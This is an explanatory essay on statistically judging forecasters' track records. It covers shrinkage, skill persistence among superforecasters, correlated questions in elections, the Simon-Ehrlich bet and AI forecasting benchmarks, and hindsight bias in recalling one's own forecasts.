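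The formula assumes that everyone's score is equally noisy, but Aldous's simulations show how this can fail. Forecasters who often stray far from the crowd have noisier scores than those who stay close to it. If the noise per question is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the weight after 20 questions drops from 0.44 to 0.17. A researcher should therefore shrink bold forecasters' scores more, unless there is reason to think that skill also varies more among them. Forecasters remembered for one spectacular hit need the most shrinkage, because they have few questions, make bold forecasts and were noticed because of the result.

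### How well does accuracy last?

The skill spread of 0.02 was an assumption. If forecasters hardly differed, the weight would be near zero however many questions they answered, and a researcher could ignore track records. The best evidence that they do differ comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments run from 2011 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Participants gave probabilities for world events, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria until a certain date.

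Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. The average person tried 121 of the 199 questions. Because some people could have chosen easier questions, the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent a person's results are across questions, and got 0.88 out of a possible 1.

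Alpha estimates the same quantity as the shrinkage weight, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If 0.88 is the weight for all 199 questions, a forecaster's own record gets a weight of one half after about 27 questions. If 0.88 is the weight for the 121 questions that people typically answered, the record gets that weight after about 16. The 25 questions in the worked example are near the cautious end of this range.

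Mellers and colleagues also picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had answered 15 on average. On the remaining questions over the two years, the groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart, about the gap one would expect after shrinkage. The standard deviation of the forecasters' overall scores was 0.29 in the same units, or about 0.27 without the noise, so choosing the top and bottom 100 of 743 on 15 questions each should leave a true gap of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

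Fifteen questions are too few to reliably identify a good forecaster. The weight on one person's 15 results is only about 0.36 to 0.48, so many people in the top group owed their place partly to luck. Averaging over 100 people removes most of that luck, leaving mainly the difference in skill between the groups. A researcher can therefore use a short record much more safely to choose members of a large panel than to decide whether to believe a particular person.

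Another test is to score the same people in two periods and see how closely the results agree. If skill doesn't change, the correlation between scores from two equally long periods is an estimate of the shrinkage weight for one of them. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) did this for a later IARPA tournament by splitting the questions in the order they resolved. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared successive seasons of the Good Judgment Project, where some people stated probabilities in polls and others traded in play-money prediction markets.

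| Forecasters | Questions in each period | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 326 volunteers, 2018 | 94 and 94 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| 547 paid online workers, 2019 | 199 and 199 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 412 people in polls, seasons 2 and 3 | 114 and 147 | 0.37 |
| 244 people in polls, seasons 3 and 4 | 147 and 136 | 0.44 |
| 237 market traders, seasons 2 and 3 | 114 and 147 | 0.25 |
| 508 market traders, seasons 3 and 4 | 147 and 136 | 0.18 |

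The table lists the number of questions offered, but most people answered far fewer. The paid workers answered about 55 of the 398 questions on average, or 27 in each half. At 27 questions per half, correlations of 0.54 to 0.66 imply a halfway point of about 14 to 23 questions, close to the figures from the Good Judgment Project. The volunteers answered only about 14 of 188 questions, and so unevenly that a similar calculation for them means little.

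The ranges in the first two rows come from different ways of measuring accuracy. The simplest measure averages a person's scores after adjusting for question difficulty. The others also adjust for when the forecast was made, since forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. For the paid workers, the simplest measure gave 0.54 and the others gave 0.60 and 0.66. Some people's habit of forecasting late therefore does not fully explain the persistence.

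The correlations between Good Judgment Project seasons are lower, partly because Atanasov and colleagues left out anyone who had reached the top 2%, whose results were the most extreme. The poll scores also used the group's average score for any question a forecaster skipped, which makes forecasters look more alike. In the markets, one large bet can account for much of a trader's profit or loss, so the rankings are less informative even with over a hundred questions.

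### Superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project moved the top 2% of each season's forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Asked beforehand what would happen, some experts expected the superforecasters to have been lucky and to fall back toward the average, while others expected past accuracy and intelligence to keep them ahead. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that they did not fall back at all from one year to the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a summary of Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting*, gives a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 and a retention rate of about 70%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* also gives 70% and describes it as some regression to the mean.

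Stable individual skill can't easily explain both figures. If accuracy followed a bell curve and correlated 0.65 between years, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would be in the next year's top 2%. Even a correlation of 0.9 would keep only about 60% there. Something else probably helped the superforecasters stay on top, and the obvious candidate is their elite teams. Among ordinary forecasters, Mellers and colleagues found that accuracy correlated 0.30 with working in a team and 0.17 with training in probability. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, by members of the same project, concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created. Their second-year results therefore don't cleanly measure how much their first-year results revealed about their skill.

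The fourth season provides a cleaner test. Atanasov and colleagues compared a market of 122 elite traders with one of 404 ordinary traders. Everyone in both markets worked alone, and 82 of the elite traders had come straight from the previous season's ordinary markets without ever joining an elite team. On 136 questions, the elite market's prices scored 0.173 and the ordinary market's 0.215, on the scale from 0 to 2. Team polls showed a similar gap, 0.156 against 0.203. The elite traders knew they were elite, which may have made them try harder, but most of their advantage probably came from selecting them well.

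This doesn't contradict Aldous, who questioned whether doing well in a tournament is strong evidence of ability. The project selected a group and didn't need its best forecaster to finish first. The top 2% could include a number of lucky people and still beat the rest. The average forecaster also scored 0.30 on the 0-to-2 scale, which suggests that even good forecasters were often far from certain of the right answer. The field was therefore probably unlike the one in Aldous's first simulation, whose best members knew the true probabilities.

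The number of questions made the selection possible. In the worked example, the real differences between forecasters have a standard deviation of 0.02 however many questions there are, but the standard deviation of the luck in an average score falls from 0.032 after ten questions to 0.007 after two hundred. Luck therefore accounts for about 70% of the variance in the rankings after ten questions and about 11% after two hundred. Atanasov and Himmelstein advise organisers who have the resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%.

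### Judging a forecaster before many questions resolve

Researchers rarely have 100 resolved questions, so other predictors of accuracy would be useful. Himmelstein and colleagues compared past accuracy with psychological tests of reasoning, open-mindedness and political knowledge that participants took before they began. For the volunteers, they estimated skill from earlier questions and checked it on the last 64. The tests alone had a correlation of 0.22 with later accuracy, and past accuracy alone had 0.28 to 0.41, depending on the measure. For the paid workers, the figures were 0.21 and 0.48 to 0.55. Adding the tests to past accuracy barely changed the results. A researcher with a fair number of scores can ignore the tests, but one with none can gain a little from them.

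Past performance overtook the tests as a predictor once about 20 questions had resolved. Among the volunteers, however, this early advantage came mostly from how many forecasts people had made, not how accurate they were. Until 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts was the best single predictor. Himmelstein and colleagues counted the number of different questions separately, so the effect came at least partly from people updating their forecasts on the same questions. Someone who follows a question closely enough to keep updating is probably more careful in general. The pattern didn't appear among the paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts in each session and so differed less in how active they were.

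Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe measures that need no resolved questions. One compares each person's forecasts with the average of everyone else's, treating the crowd's forecast as a fair substitute for the answer until the question resolves. This works for finding generally sensible people, but it can't identify the person who disagrees with the crowd and is right, which is often what a researcher hopes to find in a fast-changing field.

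A researcher can use all of this information by shrinking a score toward the average of people with similar habits and test results, instead of the average of all forecasters. If frequent updaters score 0.01 better than average over the long run, then a frequent updater who is 0.03 better than average after five questions has an estimated true lead of 0.01 + 0.17 × 0.02, or about 0.013. Without the information about updating, the estimate was 0.005. Most of the 0.013 lead comes from knowing how the person works, because five results can move the estimate only a little.

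## How much do correlated questions count?

Suppose a sceptic gives each of five AI milestones a 20% chance of happening this year, an optimist gives each of them 50%, and all five happen. Each milestone was 2.5 times as probable on the optimist's view, so if the five are independent, the Bayes factor in the optimist's favour is 2.5⁵, or about 98. But a single event, such as the release of a much stronger model, might decide all five. They would then happen together or not at all, so the optimist would give the whole set a 50% chance and the sceptic 20%, and the factor would be only 2.5. Someone who started at even odds should end up 99% confident in the optimist's view if the milestones are independent, but only 71% confident if one event decides them all.

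The ten stated probabilities aren't enough to determine which of these applies. If each milestone has a 20% chance, the chance that all five happen could be 20%, 0.03% or zero. The two people may also disagree about how the milestones are connected. If the sceptic thinks they stand or fall together (20% for all five) and the optimist thinks they are independent (3.1%), then five out of five favours the sceptic by 6.4 to 1, even though the sceptic gave every milestone the lower probability.

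What the researcher needs is each person's joint probability, meaning the probability of the whole set of outcomes. Forecasters can state it directly or build it from conditional forecasts, such as the probability of the second milestone if the first one happens. Say the sceptic and the optimist agree that each milestone has an 80% chance if a much stronger model comes out this year and a 5% chance if it doesn't. They disagree only about the model, which the sceptic gives 20% and the optimist 60%. Their separate probabilities for each milestone are still 20% and 50%, but now their conditional forecasts follow too:

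| Milestone | Sceptic, given the earlier passes | Optimist, given the earlier passes | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 50% | 2.50 |
| Second | 65% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Third | 79% | 80% | 1.01 |
| Fourth | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Fifth | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

The factors multiply to 3.0, the ratio of 60% to 20%. The two people disagreed only about whether the stronger model would come out, and five passes make it almost certain that it did. The milestones after the first two add almost no evidence.

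Conditional forecasts can also expose a mistake before anything resolves. In September 2020 the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 30% chance of losing the presidency if he won California. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, point out that only Hawaii and Washington DC lean more Democratic than California, so Trump could hardly win it without a national landslide. They conclude that the model's correlations between states were too low. They also note that a forecaster who sets these correlations too low has to make the range for each state too wide to get a sensible national range. FiveThirtyEight's 95% range for Joe Biden's vote share in Florida, a swing state, ran from 42% to 60%.

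### The effective number of questions

Researchers seldom have joint forecasts, so they often use a rougher correction. If N questions each carry the same amount of luck, and the luck on any two of them has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The questions are therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

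effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten questions with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Questions | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

If luck on the questions has a correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions can't exceed 1/ρ, no matter how many there are. With the earlier shrinkage figures, ten independent questions gave a forecaster's own record a weight of 0.29. If luck on the ten questions has a correlation of 0.5 instead, the weight falls to 0.07, the same as for two independent questions.

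The formula describes how precise an average is, so it only approximates a Bayes factor. In the example with the stronger model, the correlation between milestones is about 0.55 under both views, so the five milestones count as about 1.6 questions. Raising 2.5 to the power of 1.6 gives a little over 4, but the exact factor is 3.

The correlation that matters is the one that remains once a given view is assumed true. The sceptic and the optimist both think the milestones are independent. For a researcher undecided between the two views, the milestones still have a correlation of about 0.1, because one pass makes the optimist more credible and so makes the other passes more probable. Putting 0.1 into the formula would cut the Bayes factor from 98 to under 30. That would be a mistake, because this correlation comes entirely from the researcher's uncertainty about who is right, which the evidence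 is supposed to settle. A better test is to assume the sceptic is right and ask whether one pass would still make the others more likely.

Similar errors by two forecasters are a different problem from correlated questions. Two colleagues who read the same news might both underestimate inflation in Japan and turnout in Brazil. Their forecasts will be close together, which makes it hard to tell who is better, but the two questions are still separate observations. When comparing scores, the researcher needs to know whether one chance event would help the same forecaster on many questions. If an optimist always gives a higher probability than a sceptic, one strong model improves the optimist's relative score on all the questions at once. If each gives the higher probability on half of the questions, much of that luck cancels out.

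### Fifty states, one election

US presidential elections are the best-studied case, because each one resolves more than fifty forecasts on the same night. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, consider a forecaster who calls the winner in N states at each of T elections, with the same chance of being right every time. If σ² is the variance of a single call and ρ is the correlation between two calls in the same election, the variance of the forecaster's observed accuracy is

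σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

Adding states shrinks the first term, but only adding elections shrinks the second. For a single election, the formula reduces to the effective number above. If ρ is 0.3, the 204 calls from four elections with 51 contests each count as about 13 independent calls.

Grimmer and colleagues then asked how long it would take to detect skill at calling the national winner. They compared a forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight was in its first four presidential elections, with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs 6 elections, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559.

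Part of this delay comes from the pundit's own luck. Even against a fixed benchmark of one half, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs nine elections to have a 95% chance of beating it, which takes 36 years at one election every four years. Three correct calls out of four favour 75% accuracy over coin-flipping by a Bayes factor of 1.7, which is weak evidence.

In an example from the paper, a candidate's true chance of winning is 89%, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Biden in 2020, and the same election recurs every four years. A forecaster who always says 89% would need 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better record than a rival who always says 85%, but only 28 years if the rival always says 50%.

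Using state results considerably reduces the number of elections needed to tell forecasts apart. Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, including its correlations between states, and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then counted how many elections it took to distinguish that perfect forecast from four others.

| Rival forecast | Elections needed, by Brier score on states | Elections needed, by squared error in electoral votes |
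|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 14 | 29 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 529 |
| The Economist | 21 | 302 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 22 | 33 |

Even the state scores take at least 56 years, and real elections would take longer because conditions change between them. Still, this comparison doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's summary that state results add little. The paper's better argument for ignoring them is that a forecaster can be more accurate on the average state but less accurate about who becomes president, because a few swing states decide the election.

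### Judging vote shares as well as winners

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who has worked on The Economist's election model, answered Grimmer and colleagues in a blog post, *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* He agreed that accuracy alone can't show which of several serious forecasts is best. He disagreed about the comparison with a coin-flipper, because forecasters predict the margin as well as the winner, and nobody would have called 1984 or 1996 an even contest. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight made a similar point about states. A pundit guessing at random doesn't know that Wyoming will vote Republican, and one such error would lower the pundit's score by more than close states could raise it. Morris suggested a tougher benchmark, a pundit who starts from each state's previous result. Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who had called 85% of winners since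 1980 would not be reliably ahead of the coin-flipper until 2028. Gelman answered that this still ignored the margins.

Learning the vote share can provide more evidence than learning only who won. Gelman and colleagues use an example in which Biden wins if he gets at least 51.7% of the two-party vote, and a forecast of 54% with a standard deviation of 2 points gives him an 87.5% chance. Suppose a rival forecast of 52% has the same standard deviation, which gives him a 56% chance. If the 54% forecast is right, learning who won provides an average of 0.34 bits of evidence for it, and learning the vote share provides 0.72. If Biden wins with 52%, the win alone favours the 54% forecast by 1.6 to 1, but the vote share favours the rival by 1.6 to 1. When both forecasts predict a landslide, learning who won provides almost no evidence, while learning the vote share provides as much as before.

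Scoring forecasts on vote shares doesn't remove the correlation, though. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) tests FiveThirtyEight's final state forecasts on both winners and vote shares. The site's probabilities implied about 5.2 wrong calls in 56 contests, and it made 3. But Trump's vote share was higher than forecast in 47 of 51 states, and 1.9 points higher on average across all 51. His results fell on average at the 69.5th percentile of the site's ranges, instead of the expected 50th. If the states were independent, this gap would be 4.75 standard deviations, which is practically impossible by chance.

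To allow for correlation, the study estimated how often pairs of states would vote alike. It found that the standard deviation of the number of states Trump would win was 3.66, compared with 1.79 if the states were independent. It doubled the standard deviation for vote shares to match, which reduced the gap to 2.4 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.016. The 51 states then count as about 12 independent ones.

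Even this adjustment is probably too small. A national polling error shifts Trump's share in both Idaho and Florida but can change the winner only in Florida, so vote shares should be more correlated than winners are. If the correlation between vote shares were 0.3, the 51 states would count as about 3 independent ones, and the gap would be only 1.2 standard deviations. FiveThirtyEight clearly underestimated Trump in 2020, but how strongly that suggests a biased method rather than one unlucky year depends heavily on this correlation, which can't be estimated from one election.

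### Five metals, one decade

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust the world's resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. Ehrlich's side chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. By 1990 all five had become cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576. People have cited the result as proof that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity.

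The five price falls in Simon and Ehrlich's bet count for less than five independent pieces of evidence, because the same recessions, booms and shifts in industrial demand affect all five metals. Suppose a metal's price falls over a decade 60% of the time if Simon is right about the world and 40% of the time if Ehrlich is. If the metals were independent, five falls would favour Simon by 7.6 to 1. If they always moved together, the result would favour him by only 1.5 to 1, because the bet would amount to one observation of commodity markets in the 1980s.

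Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet over every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 periods, with an average return of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 84 twenty-five-year periods. The actual decade was among the 15 worst for him. They concluded that Simon had been lucky.

These periods overlap, so their results are correlated. Bets starting in 1900 and 1901 share nine of their ten years, and only ten of the 99 periods fit without overlapping. With ten independent decades, the standard error on 61.6% is about 15 percentage points, so we can't conclude from the replay that Ehrlich's side of the bet was better than even. The data also end in a commodity boom, and 1998 to 2008 gave Ehrlich his best ten-year return. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) scored each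 metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. Emmett and Grabowski's *Better lucky than good* (2022) considered what each man could have known in 1980 and concluded that, with a carefully chosen portfolio, Ehrlich should have won more often than not.

A longer series would make the result less noisy, but it might still not test what Ehrlich and Simon disagreed about. Our World in Data argues that both men's theories were about the long run, and that the long run has been closer to Simon's view. The world produces 40 times as much copper as in 1900, at prices that have hardly changed. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices measure how scarce one resource is relative to others, not how scarce resources are in absolute terms. If he is right, even a hundred independent decades of prices would not test Ehrlich's main claim.

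### How evaluations of AI forecasters count questions

Researchers who test AI systems as forecasters can ask thousands of questions, but the outcomes often share a cause. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that forecast US politics for 2025 in September 2024, when nobody knew who would win the presidency. A system that accounted for this uncertainty would average over both possible winners. A system that assumed a particular winner would have about an even chance of beating it on a large share of the questions.

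Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every later flip of a second coin has a two-thirds chance of heads, and otherwise a one-third chance. One gambler always forecasts two thirds, another always forecasts one third, and an honest forecaster says one half. Scored by the natural logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, the gambler who guessed right averages −0.64 per flip, the honest forecaster −0.69, and the gambler who guessed wrong −0.87. With enough flips, one of the gamblers almost always wins. But before the hidden coin lands, each gambler's expected score is about −0.75, worse than the honest forecaster's. More flips make the winner clearer but no more likely to be skilled. They therefore recommend testing systems over several separate periods, with different forecasting dates, so that any one big event is still unknown in only one of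 them.

Most evaluations in 2025 and 2026 correct for smaller clusters of related questions, if they correct at all. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) has 1,610 questions but only 322 outcomes, because it includes each prediction market at five dates. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) weights each market by one divided by the number of markets about the same event, which treats those markets as perfectly correlated. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) groups 4,974 questions into 4,119 clusters by event or data series and calculates its uncertainty from the clusters.

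In its tournaments for forecasting bots, Metaculus counts a group of related questions as more than one question but fewer than the full number. Under the rule it proposed in 2024, each question in a group of N logically related ones has a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1), so three questions count as 1.5 and fifteen count as 3.75. These totals equal the effective number of questions if the correlation is 0.5 in a group of three but only 0.21 in a group of fifteen. The weights moved one bot from 13th to 6th, partly because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, and moved another from 18th to 36th. They mattered much less in the spring 2026 tournament, where Metaculus found that the top ten bots were the same without the weights and only the 8th and 10th swapped places.

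The problem also affects very large test sets. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to the differences between two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. With about 860 questions per subject and a correlation of 0.01 within subjects, the whole set would count as about 1,250 independent questions.

Grouping questions by event still misses causes that affect many groups at once, such as an election, a recession or, for questions about AI, one unusually strong model. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids this by having systems forecast simulated worlds, where it can score them against a whole distribution of outcomes instead of one. This isn't possible with real forecasts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which studies AI test questions drawn from a few sources, warns that the usual corrections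 give error bars that are too narrow when there are few clusters, and that a single cluster can't show how much clusters differ. A researcher whose ten forecasts all resolved in 2025 therefore can't learn from them how unusual 2025 was. The researcher has to estimate the correlation by judgement, and it helps to try several values, since a correlation of 0.1 leaves 5.3 effective questions and one of 0.5 leaves 1.8.

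## What goes wrong when people judge their own past forecasts?

Cotra could not check her impression of her older errors because she had not recorded clear predictions. Most people don't record them either, and the calculations so far need the probabilities that people gave beforehand. Memory is a poor substitute because of hindsight bias. After learning an outcome, people tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, or how likely they had thought it was.

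### Judging a war after hearing who won

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first experiments on this in the 1970s. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only this, while each of four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. That sentence was false for three of the four groups. All the students then judged how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

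| Outcome | Average probability from students who heard no outcome | From students who heard that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and people gave the reported outcome a higher probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and students who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

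Raising a probability after seeing an outcome can be correct. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four identical wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. The judge should give the Gurkhas a 50% chance of winning a fifth war and, if they win it, more than 50% for a sixth (57% if every long-run rate of victory seemed equally plausible at the start). The mistake is to believe, after the fifth war, that one would have said 57% before it.

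Fischhoff told students how an event had turned out, then asked them to answer as if they hadn't known. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who really didn't know. When students were instead asked to guess what uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. A reviewer who knows the outcome and asks what a forecaster should have said last year is in a similar position.

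### Remembering one's own forecast

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) then tested people's memory of real forecasts. In 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible results of President Nixon's visit to Peking, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and fifteen of his visit to Moscow. Between two weeks and several months after each visit, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their numbers, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. Finally, they asked which of the events the students believed had happened.

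About three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after several months. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, with only 57% mostly remembering lower probabilities than they had given, which is not clearly different from chance. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may barely notice when something fails to happen.

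They also fitted lines to the median remembered probability for each original probability. For events that students thought had happened, the remembered probability was 54% plus 0.37 times the original. For the others, it was 7% plus 0.63 times the original. A forecast of 30% was therefore remembered as about 65% if the student thought the event had happened and 26% otherwise. The lines are rough, since some of the medians come from five or fewer answers.

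These errors can turn a poor record into a good one. The forecaster who said 70% for five events, three of which happened, had a Brier score of 0.25. With the Nixon lines, this forecaster would remember saying about 80% for the three events that happened and 51% for the two that didn't, which would score 0.13. The remembered forecasts also make the five results about four times as probable as the real ones did, a difference of two bits of spurious evidence. Even if memory moves each number by only 10 points, the score falls to 0.17, about what the real forecasts would have scored if a fourth event had happened.

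The students' real forecasts were fairly well calibrated overall, but by their own account, 10% of the events they had given no chance happened, as did 16% of those they had given about 5%. In their remembered forecasts, almost nothing with a probability below 30% had happened, which hid how often events they thought unlikely had occurred. Fischhoff and Beyth point out that such people may prepare for the wrong thing. Someone who said 30%, remembers 50%, and resolves to be ready next time for anything with a 50% chance will be just as unprepared for the next event they rate at 30%. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at this work, describes the extreme case, in which people remember a past without surprises and so face a future full of them.

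Students who had made a forecast showed about as much bias as students who had never made one and had to reconstruct what they would have said. Making a forecast helps only if the forecaster can look it up later.

### Three errors that need different remedies

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three parts. People misremember their forecast ("I said it would happen"), see the outcome as inevitable ("it had to happen"), and believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Some experiments have separated these parts, though Roese and Vohs describe the evidence as sparse. The distinction matters when people judge their own forecasts because each part distorts a different conclusion.

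Misremembering distorts the forecaster's own score, and a written record corrects it completely.

Seeing the outcome as inevitable distorts what the researcher learns about the subject. Suppose an AI passes a test that it had a 70% chance of passing if progress is fast and a 20% chance if progress is slow. The Bayes factor is 3.5 in favour of fast progress, or 1.8 bits. A researcher who expected slow progress may now feel that the pass was always likely either way, and raise the 20% to 50%. The factor then falls to 1.4, or about 0.5 bits, which loses nearly three quarters of the evidence. Looking up the original forecast prevents this only if the researcher also wrote down what the rival view implied. For anything that nobody wrote down, the best remedy is to explain how the other outcomes could have come about. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment in which doctors who gave a reason for each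 competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias about the correct one. They advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of ten tend to conclude that the alternatives were implausible.

Believing that one could have foreseen an outcome distorts judgments about people. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, participants watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had had an affair. Those who were told they had guessed right later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. A recorded probability shows what the forecaster said, but not what a sensible forecaster could have said with the same information. To judge that, the researcher also needs the reasons, written down before the outcome makes some of them look more relevant than others. Steinhardt had published the reasons for his forecasts, so he could make this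 judgment when he found that he had forgotten a source of improvement.

Self-esteem can push this last error in either direction. After a bad outcome, people who felt in control tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it all along. A researcher may therefore be too lenient about their own misses and too harsh about other people's. Professional pride can have a similar effect. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence observes that analysts rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by events.

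Hindsight bias may partly be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people learned the true values of some things they had earlier estimated. Their memories of their old estimates shifted toward the truth, and their estimates for new things improved. Someone who misremembers a forecast may therefore still have learned something about the subject, and they can keep a record of their forecasts without losing what they learned.

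### How large is the bias?

Hindsight bias is modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more probable. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average gap of 0.39. With a gap of that size, the typical person who knows the outcome rates it more probable than about 65% of the people who don't.

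Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material. Researchers' forecasts are more like the real events and case histories, which showed smaller effects.

Replications of Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt and two failed ones. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated with 890 people the experiment that told students to ignore the outcome. The same project repeated a related experiment on how surprising scientific results seem, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an average gap of 0.40 standard deviations among 608 people. A preregistered replication in Brazil in 2025, with 431 people, found no significant difference,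 and a gap of only 0.12 when it pooled all the comparisons. The bias is probably real, but Fischhoff's 10 points may be larger than a typical researcher should expect.

The evidence on remedies is also mixed. Roese and Vohs call considering other outcomes consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Their comparison combines different methods, so it doesn't show that considering other outcomes fails. Still, looking up what one wrote is safer than trying hard to be fair.

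### Explaining away a miss

Forecasters who have a record of what they predicted can still argue about what a miss means. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for forecasts on questions such as the future of the Soviet Union, then interviewed them again once the outcomes were known. Experts who were 80% confident were right only about half the time. Many of those who were wrong explained the miss in a way that left their views intact.

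Experts often explained a failed forecast by saying it had almost come true. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts tended to deny that history had nearly taken a course that would have embarrassed their theories. Experts who most wanted simple, settled explanations did this most, yet they readily agreed that history had nearly gone another way when that suited them. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, Tetlock's later book *Expert Political Judgment* adds the defences of being wrong only about timing and of having had bad luck. Tetlock also lists the claims that a condition of the forecast was never met and that an outside shock intervened.

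A forecaster's defence of a missed forecast can be true. It is legitimate if the forecast already allowed for it, and we can then use the forecast's numbers to work out how much of the miss it excuses.

Forecasters may excuse a miss by saying they only got the timing wrong. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that an AI will first pass some test this year, 20% for next year, and 20% for later or never. If the year ends without a pass, these numbers imply a 50% chance for next year, so the forecaster can still reasonably expect a pass fairly soon. But if a rival gave this year only a 10% chance, the odds favoring the rival rise by a factor of 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, and the timing excuse doesn't cancel that. A forecaster who gave no dates can always blame timing, and so earns little credit if the event happens.

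A researcher can reasonably blame bad luck when a single 80% forecast fails, since such forecasts should fail one time in five. Bad luck is a much weaker explanation when many forecasts in a set fail. If ten unrelated events each had an 80% chance of happening, five or fewer would happen only about 3% of the time.

Forecasters can claim to have been almost right only if someone forecast the margin. Christiano's 8% covered narrow passes as well as easy ones, so the factor of 2 against him stands, even though OpenAI's model scored exactly the minimum for gold at the 2025 Olympiad and would have missed it with one point fewer. If he and Yudkowsky had forecast the score itself, a narrow pass would have counted less against him than a perfect paper. Forecasts of vote shares distinguish narrow results from wide ones in the same way.

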